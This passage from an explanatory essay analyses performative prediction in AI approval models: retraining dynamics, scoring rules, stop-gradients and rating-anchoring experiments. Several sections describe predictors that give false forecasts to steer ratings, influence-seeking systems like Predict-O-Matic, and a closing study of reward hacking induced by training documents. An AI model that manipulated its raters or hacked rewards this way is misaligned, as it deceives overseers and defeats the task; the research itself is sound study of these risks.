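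A ratio above 1 removes the guarantee, but retraining can still converge, depending on the direction of the influence. With the resentful raters, the steep slope is negative and full retraining oscillates. In the original file example, ρ is also 1.6, but T is an increasing function, so successive predictions move in one direction until they reach a fixed point. Retraining always converges in that example, but the developer can no longer be sure that there is only one fixed point.

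The paper also covers a developer who takes one gradient step per deployment instead of refitting completely. Under squared error, its proof guarantees convergence only when ρ is below one half, a stricter condition than the one for full retraining. Training can still converge when this condition isn't met, as half steps do with the resentful raters. In practice, either condition may be hard to meet. Farina and Perdomo describe the assumption that predictions have only weak and smooth effects as "patently false in practice", because people often act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold.

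### One economy, two rules

Small steps and full retraining settle on the same fixed points in the file example, but in a well-known model of inflation, two ways of forming expectations settle on opposite fixed points. QuantEcon works through the version that Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder used in a laboratory experiment.

People in this economy live for two periods. They receive 6 units of a good when young and 1 when old, and they can save only by holding money. The government prints money to buy 1 unit per young person each period, which causes inflation. Gross inflation is next period's price divided by this period's, so a value of 2 means that prices double. Young people who expect gross inflation of e save (6 − e)/2 units.

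The government can pay for its purchases at either of two constant rates of inflation. If prices double each period, young people save 2 units and inflation reduces the value of their savings by half, which gives the government the 1 unit it needs. If prices triple, they save only 1.5 units and lose two-thirds of the value, which is again 1 unit, but everyone is worse off than when prices double.

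Suppose first that people foresee inflation perfectly. If prices have just slightly more than doubled, the money that old people hold buys less, so the young need to save less to absorb it and the new money. But with perfect foresight, they save less only if inflation will be even higher next period. Next period's gross inflation is 5 − 6/π, where π is this period's. From 2.01, inflation moves away from the better rate of 2 and towards the worse rate of 3, reaching 2.07 after five periods, 2.37 after ten and 2.996 after 25.

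Now suppose that people learn from experience. If they expect a constant rate e, actual inflation is

T(e) = (6 − e)/(4 − e).

People who expect 2.5 get 2.33, so they lower their forecast. The slope of T is 0.5 at the better rate and 2 at the worse one, so only the better rate is E-stable. In QuantEcon's simulations, people forecast by least squares. From an initial belief of 2.99, they came within 0.001 of the better rate in 17 periods. From 3.01, expected inflation kept rising until savings no longer covered the government's purchases, and the monetary economy collapsed in the fifth period. Perfect foresight would settle at the worse rate, which under learning is the edge of the better rate's basin of attraction.

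Both rates are equilibria however people form their expectations, but which one the economy reaches depends on the learning rule as well as on the economy itself. A developer therefore cannot tell where training will end up just from knowing all the predictions that could come true for an approval model.

#### What people did

Marimon and Sunder (1993), in *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, report that inflation in their experiment tended to end close to the better rate or somewhat below it. They didn't observe the paths that perfect foresight predicts. In QuantEcon's account of the sessions, paid subjects played the young and the old, and the young stated how much they would sell for money at each price. Subjects waiting for a turn competed for a cash prize by forecasting prices, and their errors were about as large as those of least-squares forecasts from the same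 data. Marimon and Sunder still caution that simple learning models leave out the uncertainty in the market and some of the biases in subjects' behaviour.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. QuantEcon cites a 1993 study by Selahattin İmrohoroğlu that fitted the model to the German hyperinflation and found inflation moving towards the higher rate. The study assumed rational expectations, so it isn't a direct test of learning, but its finding conflicts with the predictions of learning models.

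Small changes in what people know can also change the result. Adam, Evans and Honkapohja (2003) found that paths near the high-inflation state become stable under learning if enough people can use data from the current period instead of waiting for it. Earlier studies had found that people can't learn their way to that state. Lifespan matters too. According to QuantEcon, James Bullard and John Duffy found in 1993 that if people live for four or more periods, least-squares learning fails to converge to an equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

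#### A case where learning picks the worse outcome

Learning does not reliably lead to good equilibria. In a counterexample from Benjamin Bental, which QuantEcon reproduces, a household lives forever and values holding money for its own sake. The government again pays for its purchases by printing money. With QuantEcon's numbers, the only equilibrium with constant inflation has prices rising by about 0.5% per period. There are also many equilibria in which inflation changes over time and eventually becomes deflation, with money gaining 5% in value each period. The government can still pay for its purchases in these equilibria because people hold so much money.

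All the deflationary equilibria are better for the household than constant inflation, but least-squares learning leads to constant inflation, where the slope of T is only about 0.1. The slope measures whether small errors correct themselves, which is unrelated to how well off anyone is. Likewise, in the file example, the bad equilibrium at 0.826 is just as E-stable as the one at 0.064.

### When an E-stable prediction can't be learned

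E-stability doesn't always predict which equilibrium a learner will reach. Results for least squares had suggested that learners reach exactly the E-stable equilibria. Heinemann (2000), in *Convergence of Adaptive Learning and Expectational Stability*, examined this conjecture using stochastic gradient learning, which adjusts a model a little after each observation. Chryssi Giannitsarou gave a counterexample in 2005, an E-stable equilibrium that such a learner doesn't converge to.

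The problem can't arise with a single prediction and small steps, because the learner can only move towards the approval it observes or away from it. With several predictions, the speed at which each one changes also matters. Here is an invented example, simpler than the economic ones. Let x and y be small errors in an assistant's predictions for deleting files and archiving email. Suppose that these errors change approval of deletion by 2x − 2y and approval of archiving by 2x − y. If both predictions adjust at the same speed, then

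dx/dt = x − 2y and dy/dt = 2x − 2y.

The errors spiral in to zero, so the fixed point is E-stable. But if the prediction for deletion adjusts more than twice as fast as the one for archiving, the errors spiral outwards. An error in the deletion prediction tends to reinforce itself, and the archiving prediction adjusts too slowly to correct it.

Gradient training is quite likely to adjust predictions about different actions at different speeds. If a model has a separate parameter for each action, each rating changes only the parameter for the action rated, so predictions about common actions adjust faster. Least squares corrects for how often each action occurs. Large neural networks share parameters across actions and are often trained with more elaborate methods, so it is harder to work out which of their predictions adjust faster.

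Christev and Slobodyan (2013), in *Learnability of E–Stable Equilibria*, applied this concern to monetary policy. They found that when least squares converges slowly to an equilibrium, other methods can fail to learn it reliably, even if it is unique and E-stable, and they proposed a stricter version of the test. A developer who computes the slopes of the response map for an approval model should therefore also simulate the actual training method.

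### Repeated training on a model's own answers

Language-model developers often let the current model produce the answers that people compare in the next round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that repeated training of this kind can oscillate or collapse even if people's preferences never change. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model directly on comparisons while keeping it close to a reference model. After each round, the share of answer i in the model's output is proportional to

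(its current share)^α × (its share in a fixed base model)^(1−α) × exp(β × wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the chance that people prefer answer i to an answer drawn from the comparison pool. The developer controls three settings:

- α is how far the reference model follows the current model instead of the fixed base model.
- λ is the share of the comparison pool that comes from the current model, with the rest from a fixed source.
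- β, which is unrelated to the β of the convergence theorem, is how strongly each round responds to people's preferences.

#### Collapse

Suppose there are two answers, people prefer answer 1 in 60% of comparisons, and the base model produces both equally often. Then w₁ is 0.1 higher than w₂, whatever the pool contains. With β = 4 and α = 0, the model produces answer 1 about 60% of the time, which happens to match people's preferences. With α = 0.9, each round starts from a reference that already favours answer 1, and its share rises to about 98%. With α = 1, the odds in favour of answer 1 grow by about half each round, and answer 2 eventually disappears.

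Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for longer lists of answers when people's preferences are consistent. This means that people rank the answers in one order, and their preference for an answer is at least as strong when the alternative is further down the list. If α = 1, the model ends up giving only the top answer. If α is below 1, the top answer's share approaches 100% as βλ/(1−α) grows. They argue that a more diverse base model can't fundamentally prevent this, though it does help in the case of two answers. If the base model gave answer 2 90% of the time, answer 1 would end up with about 86% at α = 0.9 instead of 98%. But the base model's effect stays the same size, while repeated training multiplies the effect of people's preferences by ten.

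#### Oscillation

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As the model produces more of A, more comparisons include A, and the answer that beats it wins more often. That answer then becomes common and gives way to the next. Suppose each answer in the cycle wins with probability 0.5 + m. Chen and colleagues prove that an even mixture of the three is unstable, and that nearby starts oscillate without converging, if

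α² + m²β²λ²/3 > 1.

When people prefer the winner 80% of the time, m = 0.3. With α = 0.5, the model oscillates if βλ is above 5. With α = 1, it oscillates at any positive βλ, because no fixed reference pulls it back.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which training converges to a single mixture from any start, whatever people's preferences are:

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

P is the table of probabilities that each answer beats each other answer, and the norm ‖P − ½‖ measures how far these probabilities are from even. In the same three-answer cycle with α = 0.5, the condition holds if βλ is below about 1.9. Between 1.9 and 5, small departures from the even mixture die out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point. As with ρ, the guarantee is conservative. It also doesn't cover whether the mixture is a good one.

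#### Tests on human ratings

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 answers that people had scored on several qualities. For each prompt, they took four answers and turned differences in score into probabilities of winning a comparison. After filtering, they had 4,924 cases with consistent preferences and 118 with cycles. They applied the formula to each case for 3,000 rounds, starting from an even mixture.

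In the consistent cases, raising either α or βλ sharply reduced the variety of answers, often almost to a single answer. In the cyclic cases, raising either increased the oscillation on average, though cases differed widely at high settings. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for Direct Preference Optimization, a more widely used method of training on comparisons.

These experiments test the equations on preferences derived from human scores, without training a language model. The cycles arise partly because the researchers chose at random which quality to compare for each pair of answers, so A could beat B on one quality, B could beat C on another, and C could beat A on a third. The 118 cases therefore show how the training formula behaves when preferences form a cycle, but they are poor evidence of how often real raters' preferences form one.

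## Which prediction an agent chooses when it foresees its influence

A predictor that foresees its own influence can compare predictions by their effects, which ordinary retraining cannot do. Its choice then depends on its goal, and even a predictor that aims only for accuracy can have a reason to give false forecasts.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happens. Under squared error, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of p loses (1 − p)² points if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average loss is

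q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, the first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 40% has an average loss of 0.22. The forecast doesn't change the weather, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does best by reporting what it believes. Squared error is therefore strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models.

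When a forecast affects approval, q becomes T(p), and both terms depend on the forecast. A predictor can then gain from a slightly inaccurate forecast that makes the ratings easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare this to a trader who holds many securities that pay $1 each if an event happens. If buying more of them makes the event more likely, the trader may overpay for a few to raise the value of those already held, so we can no longer infer the trader's beliefs from the price the trader will pay.

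Under squared error, the best forecast, unless it is exactly 0 or 1, satisfies

p − T(p) = T′(p) · (p − ½).

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the response map is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%, and either would be a coincidence. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If the response map is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

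### What an accurate predictor would choose

In the file example, the predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Resulting approval | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.245 |
| 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.144 |
| 0.920 | 0.854 | 0.129 |

The best-scoring forecast is about 0.03, even though about 6% of raters then approve. It scores slightly better than the good equilibrium at 0.064 because it makes the assistant delete less often, which makes the ratings a little more uniform. Both score far better than the bad equilibrium at 0.826. A predictor that can compare all possible forecasts and picks the best-scoring one would therefore keep the assistant from deleting files.

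This is partly luck. Custom in the example treats deletion and restraint alike, so for any independent rate below one half, the best forecast is at the low end. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example without that symmetry, in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is p, the actual probability is

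p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the agent forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the run then has that chance of happening. Under squared error, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, because a run that is 90% likely is as predictable as one that is 10% likely. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 100%. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.054.

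Having only one fixed point, and a harmless one, doesn't prevent the problem either. If raters recall one past occasion instead of a matching pair, the only prediction that comes true is the independent rate, 0.30. Its expected squared error is 0.21, because ratings that split 30 to 70 are hard to predict. If the predictor forecasts 0 instead, the assistant never deletes anything, 6% of raters approve, and the expected squared error falls to 0.06. A predictor that minimizes expected squared error would therefore choose 0 over 0.30, even though 0 matches neither the resulting approval rate nor the independent one.

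An agent that seeks approval for its deletions would instead choose 0.826, which has the highest approval of the three predictions that come true. But if the developer counts approval of whatever the assistant does, and everyone who rejects deletion approves of restraint, the assistant does best by never deleting. In that case 94% of raters approve of its restraint, whereas at most 86% would approve of its deletions.

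A scoring rule can mix the two goals and still be proper. Suppose the developer keeps squared error but adds one point whenever a rater approves. If forecasts have no influence, the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the honest forecast still scores best in expectation. But if the predictor can influence ratings, the honest forecast of 0.826 now scores better than the honest forecast of 0.064, and the best forecast is about 0.95. Treutlein and Hudson use an equivalent rule to prove that a strictly proper score can favour either outcome. They also prove that every symmetric rule favours the fixed points furthest from 50%.

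### How large the errors can be

How strongly forecasts affect outcomes limits the error of the best forecast. If the slope of the response map always stays between -L and L, the error is at most L/2 under squared-error scoring and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. These limits are useful when influence is weak. In the file example, L is 1.6, so the squared-error limit is 80 percentage points, but the actual error is under three.

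For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a different rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially with the probability. To guarantee an error of at most one point in the file example, the penalty for the same small misreport would have to be about 400 billion times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A model trained this way would learn almost nothing about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance.

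The exponential rule also favours the highest fixed point. In the file example, it would make the predictor almost perfectly honest and lead it to the bad equilibrium. A mirrored version of the rule would favour the lowest fixed point, but the developer would have to know in advance which of the two was better.

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response map with a given L. When influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to L. This matters for approval models because many feedback forms have more than two outcomes, such as thumbs up, thumbs down and no rating. The result concerns a predictor scored alone, but researchers have also proposed scoring several predictors against one another.

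Oesterheld and colleagues simulated linear response maps to see how large the errors might be in practice. With two outcomes and squared error, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. For example, suppose the only correct forecast is 51%, and each extra point of forecast adds half a point to the true probability. The forecast with the best expected score is 100%, but the event happens only 75.5% of the time when that forecast is made.

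They also generated 1,000 random maps with five outcomes, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. The average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, and the middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so they aren't percentage points for any one outcome. The best forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. Substantial errors were common among these random linear maps, but the maps weren't designed to resemble human raters, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the error in a real approval model.

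### How bad a correct prediction can be

Making a predictor honest would still leave the question of which correct prediction it gives. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A self-confirming prediction has to match what happens once people know about it. It doesn't have to match what would have happened without it.
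2. People's reactions therefore determine which predictions come true. Suppose a donor has written a cheque for £1 million and could give anything from nothing to £2 million. The donor asks you to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than you predict. The only correct prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction is £2 million.
3. Neither the original plan nor the size of the reaction makes any difference. A donor who adds or subtracts a penny produces the same two extremes. If the range were wider, the correct prediction would be more extreme still.
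4. Some predictions lead people to do things they would not otherwise have considered. The owner of a profitable company who hears a trusted forecast of zero profit may close it, which makes the forecast true.

The donor example depends on the gift rising by exactly £1 for every extra £1 predicted, so that nothing pulls it back towards the original plan. If it rose by only 90p, subtracting £1 would move the correct prediction by just £10. In the file example, independent views keep a weight of 0.2, so no prediction below 0.06 or above 0.86 can come true. Armstrong thought that ordinary donors are less sensitive to predictions than this, and that the two outcomes would usually be fairly close.

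The fourth step seems much stronger, because it needs only a prediction that changes people's plans. The danger depends on whether the predictor can find such predictions. A simple model trained on past stock prices probably couldn't, but one that understood its readers well might. Armstrong worried that a system could gradually learn to find them from small successes.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system that is built to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Sempere, 2020) lists several of the problems in the story. One is that the system's answers shape events, so stocks rise or fall if it says they will. Another is a push towards whatever is easiest to predict. The main character keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping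 on a human face forever, a future that would be easy to predict.

The system might not need to model itself in detail. As Maxwell (2019) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a predictor could have a rough outside view of itself as a thing whose "predictions always seem to come true", and then treat its own tentative answer as evidence for that answer. The drift can also happen without any search for influence. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do next, and tends to do what it says. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular again.

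### Whether training produces a predictor that seeks influence

All of this assumes a predictor that chooses its forecasts to get the best score, but training may not produce one. In an essay on systems that only answer questions, Hudson and Treutlein consider a model trained on historical data, which its predictions can't have affected. A model that maximises its expected score would behave the same on those data as one that simply reports its estimates, so the data don't determine which of the two the developer gets.

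A score-maximiser and a model that just reports its estimates would differ only once people reacted to their predictions. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the forecast were 80%, and a 30% chance if the forecast were 30%. A score-maximiser chooses 80%, because outcomes that split 80 to 20 are easier to predict than ones that split 30 to 70. A model that just reports its estimates could give either forecast, and which one it gives depends on something else, such as which it considers first.

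Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest reporter and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which report would score highest, which brings no benefit in training. I would be cautious about relying on this argument, since a preference for simplicity is hard to verify in a large network.

The argument also applies less well to approval models that developers keep retraining. Their training data do contain the effects of earlier predictions, so a model could in principle learn to exploit those effects. In the file example, it would have to look ahead to do so, because raters judge by past conduct and today's prediction mainly affects later ratings. A predictor that considers each forecast on its own, which Hudson and Treutlein call myopic, gains almost nothing by distorting it. They think training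 may well produce myopic predictors by default, but they know of no way to check for myopia or make it more likely. They consider a predictor that ignores every effect of its forecasts even safer, but unlikely to arise by default. One proposal for getting closer to such a predictor is to train only on predictions that nobody has seen.

### Training that ignores influence

Whether training rewards influence depends on how the developer calculates each update. Under squared error, a model that predicts p and receives a rating y, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, has a loss of (p − y)². Ordinary training treats y as a fixed number and asks only how the loss would change if p were different. Averaged over many ratings, the slope it follows is

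2(p − T(p)).

This is zero only at a fixed point. A method that also counted the effect of p on the ratings would follow the slope

2(p − T(p)) + T′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term rewards the model for making ratings more predictable. At the low fixed point in the file example, the first slope is zero and the second is about 0.11, so only the second method would lower the prediction further.

Machine-learning software has a command, usually called stop-gradient or detach, that makes training treat a quantity as fixed in this way. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), prove that small updates of the first kind converge to a fixed point from nearby if the slope of the response map there is below 1. Under squared error these updates are the same as partial retraining, so they also have the same basins of attraction:

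| Starting prediction | Small steps that ignore influence | Small steps that count influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| 0.55 | 0.064 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.826 | 0.92 |

The middle row shows that counting influence can make the result much worse. At 0.55 the ratings are split almost evenly, so they are nearly as unpredictable as possible. Raising the prediction makes them more uniform, which outweighs the growing inaccuracy. The boundary between the two outcomes drops from 0.57 to about 0.52. An accuracy-seeking predictor reaches the low end from there only if it compares predictions that are far apart, instead of improving its score in small steps.

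Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients because the resulting predictions are honest and the system doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. But a model that starts at 0.60 still ends at the bad equilibrium, even though its predictions are honest. Treutlein and Hudson recommend, as the safest option, predictors that forecast only things they can't influence.

Some common methods also bring the missing term back. Reinforcement learning can try different predictions and reinforce those that score well, which gives a prediction credit for the ratings it caused. Choosing between finished models can do the same. Suppose a developer tests two approval models on raters who recall a single occasion, and runs each model long enough for habits to form. One predicts 0.30 and is exactly right, while the other predicts 0 and is off by six percentage points. The second has the lower squared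 error on individual ratings, 0.06 against 0.21, so a developer who chose it for that reason would be selecting for influence, even though each model's own training ignored it.

Dividing the influence among many predictors can also bring forecasts close to a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. In equilibrium, a trader with little weight has little reason to misreport. With 100 equal traders and the file example's response map, each forecast would be within one percentage point of the truth. Dividing the influence doesn't determine which fixed point the market reaches, either.

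### Whose decision theory counts

An agent can also be linked to an outcome that it doesn't cause, for example because many copies of it make the same choice. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should take such links into account, and their standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box, which always contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

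Under evidential decision theory, you evaluate an action by what you should expect to happen, given that you take it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, you should expect $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so you should take one. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what the action causes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking one.

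Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory describes an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. The overseer uses a decision theory to evaluate the agent's action, and the agent uses one to choose the action that will earn the best score. The theory that describes the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees.

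Suppose the overseer sees the money and scores the agent by the amount. A causal agent reasons that it can't change what is in the box, so it takes both, whichever decision theory the overseer holds. Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer would score taking both boxes higher, so even an evidential agent would take both.

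Developers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer should therefore have the overseer score each action before seeing its results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the results, developers need to get both theories right.

His proofs assume an overseer who estimates the value of outcomes, whereas the raters in the file example go by custom. The agent's decision theory still matters with such raters. Suppose thousands of copies of the assistant delete files at every opportunity, and everyone who rejects deletion approves of restraint. One copy's choice has almost no effect on custom, so a causal agent compares 86% approval for deleting with 14% for holding back. It deletes, and the bad equilibrium persists. An evidential agent expects the other copies to choose as it does, so it compares 86%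 approval if they all delete with 94% if they all hold back and custom adjusts. It therefore holds back, which takes it out of the bad equilibrium.

When an agent aims for accuracy and its forecast is linked to the outcome without causing it, an evidential agent gives false forecasts because it chooses whichever forecast goes with the best score. A causal agent treats the outcome as given, so it can settle only on a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcome. Causal reasoning no longer prevents false forecasts when raters see the forecast and react to it, because the forecast then affects their ratings.

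## What experiments show about each step of the loop

Several predictions of approval can each come true only if ratings respond steeply enough to what people see or are used to. The file example assumed that they do. Experiments with films, television, news comments and music have tested how seeing a number changes people's ratings. Newer experiments have tested whether language models behave the way similar models are described in text they have processed.

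### Ratings move towards the number on the screen

Film recommenders are convenient for studying the effect because a site can show its predicted rating as the user enters a real one. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports that users tend to give ratings closer to the prediction shown, whether or not it is accurate. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions. This ability gives some protection against crudely falsified predictions, but less against self-fulfilling ones, which nobody has tampered with and which match the ratings that follow.

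In the first two of its three laboratory experiments, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) looked at people's preferences for television programmes at the time they watched them. The recommendation still acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards itself. This makes it less likely that the effect arises because people who saw a film months ago have no firm opinion left and borrow the system's. The pull was "continuous and linear" over a range of altered predictions, so a distortion twice as large moved ratings about twice as far.

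The linearity of the effect matters more for the loop than its existence. If the pull is linear with a slope below 1, the independent rate is the only fixed point, as it is with raters who recall a single past occasion, so retraining would correct a mistaken prediction.

An error that the system adds again in every round doesn't disappear in this way, so even a linear pull can do damage. If the interface always displays five points more than the model predicts, and the displayed figure has an influence weight of k, the fixed point is s + 0.05k/(1 − k). That is five points too high when k = 0.5, and 20 points too high when k = 0.8. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* raises the related concern that ratings anchored on earlier recommendations contaminate the system's inputs and make its later recommendations worse.

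### One false vote

People are also influenced by other people's verdicts. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site by giving comments a false vote at random. The votes had to be random because a comment with many early votes might just be a good comment. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes three groups of comments: those that started with one false positive vote, those that started with one false negative vote, and those left alone.

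The fake positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Both are relative increases. If 5 readers in 100 would have voted for a comment anyway, a 32% increase brings that to 6.6 in 100. If a comment would have ended with a score of 2, a 25% increase adds half a point, which is less than the vote the researchers added.

With a slope above 1, each extra vote would bring in more than one further vote, and the effect of the false vote would keep growing. A 25% increase looks more like a lasting but limited effect. But comments on a news site presumably lose their readers quickly, which could stop the growth early even if the slope were above 1.

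Comments given a false negative vote received more negative votes than usual, but also more positive ones, and their final scores were slightly, though not significantly, above the control group's. Readers seem to have corrected a score they thought unfair. If raters treat an AI system's actions in the same way, mistakenly low predictions should be harder to sustain than mistakenly high ones. Of the two stable fixed points in the file example, the bad one at 0.826 would then be more robust than the one at 0.064. But raters may not react this way, because readers of the site could see the unfair score, while the raters in the file example see only what the assistant does.

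### Parallel music markets

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes a series of experiments that let the influence build up over time in an online music market. Visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of several separate "worlds". In most worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in one independent world they saw no counts.

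The first two experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, with about 700 in each of the eight influenced worlds and about 1,400 in the independent one. The first experiment scattered the songs over a grid, and the second listed them by popularity, which made the influence stronger. Success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts, especially in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. A third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, gave similar results.

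The worlds' charts could differ for a long time even if there were only one equilibrium. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the counts give every past visitor equal weight. A gap between two worlds would eventually close, but ten times as many visitors would shrink it by only about 37%. Worlds with 700 visitors each could therefore look settled on different charts while they were still slowly converging.

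Salganik and Watts tested false predictions more directly in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. After a period of showing accurate counts, they inverted the popularity ranking in some worlds, so that visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false ranking came true. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not come true. People also downloaded fewer songs overall in the inverted worlds.

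The recovery of the best songs resembles a result from the file example, where an action can't get stuck at a low approval rate if more than about 88% of independent raters approve of it. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could work. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the best one instead. Their choices give others a reason to depart from the popular choice too, and the best option gradually becomes the most popular.

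In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed data from 14,000 of the market's users and split each choice into two steps: whether to try a song, and whether to download it after trying it. Their model suggests that social influence matters only at the first step, when a song's popularity leads people to try it, and that they then decide mostly for themselves whether to download it.

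This is encouraging for approval models whose raters examine what they rate, but less so for ratings given without looking, such as the almost automatic approvals that users of Anthropic's coding agent gave to permission requests. This also means that some of what looks like influence on ratings may be influence on which things get rated, which is closer to the problem of actions that an agent never tests.

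### Whether the slope exceeds 1

None of these results gives a slope for people's approval of an AI system's conduct, but they narrow down where a slope above 1 might come from.

Approval can't rise by more than 100 points as the prediction goes from 0 to 100%, so the average slope over the whole range is at most 1, even if some stretches are steeper. An experiment that compares a prediction of 0% with one of 100% therefore can't detect a slope above 1, however strong the influence is. An experiment that compares 20% with 80%, the levels Deutchman and colleagues used for rare and common behaviour, could detect one if approval differed by more than 60 points. The raters in the file example would approve 10.7% of the time at 20% and 81.3% of the time at 80%, a difference of 70.6 points. Deutchman and colleagues found that people's judgements shifted, but a shift can be statistically clear and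 still be far smaller than 60 points.

The linear anchoring in the television experiments is also evidence against a steep stretch, but only for the kind of rating those experiments measured. A developer who converts ratings on a scale into yes-or-no approval can create a steep stretch without any change in how people respond. Suppose raters' independent scores are spread evenly between 3 and 4 stars, and the developer counts 3.5 stars or more as approval, so half of them approve. Suppose also that each percentage point of predicted approval above 50% raises everyone's score by 0.015 stars, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. Each extra point then leads another 1.5% of raters to approve, so the slope is 1.5, and predictions of 0, 50% and 100% would all come true. If the same raters' scores were spread evenly between 2 and 5 stars, the slope would be only 0.5, because fewer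 raters would be close to the cutoff, and 50% would be the only prediction to come true.

Majority voting, which Schroeder and colleagues used in their tagging experiment, has a similar effect. Suppose an approval model predicts the chance that a majority of five raters will approve, and each rater approves with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6a, where 0.5 is the independent approval rate and a is the displayed prediction. Each rater's chance of approving then rises with the prediction at a slope of 0.6. Near an even split, majority voting among five raters magnifies small changes in that chance by a factor of 1.875, so the chance of majority approval rises at a slope of about 1.1. As a result, predictions of about 15%, 50% and 85% would all come true.

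On this evidence, a slope above 1 seems unlikely for individuals who examine something and rate it on a scale. It is much more plausible when a developer applies cutoffs or majority votes to ratings from people who nearly agree or are evenly split. Developers routinely use such rules to clean up noisy labels.

### What a language model expects of itself

Predictions can also enter the loop through the agent. Some of the text used to train language models describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model trained on such descriptions comes to expect AI systems to behave badly, and then behaves badly itself. This expectation is about conduct rather than approval, but it matters to the loop because raters get used to the conduct they see.

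Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as constantly hacking its rewards and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking, and words related to it were about equally common in both. Any difference between models trained on the two sets should therefore come from what the documents claimed, rather than from their subject or style.

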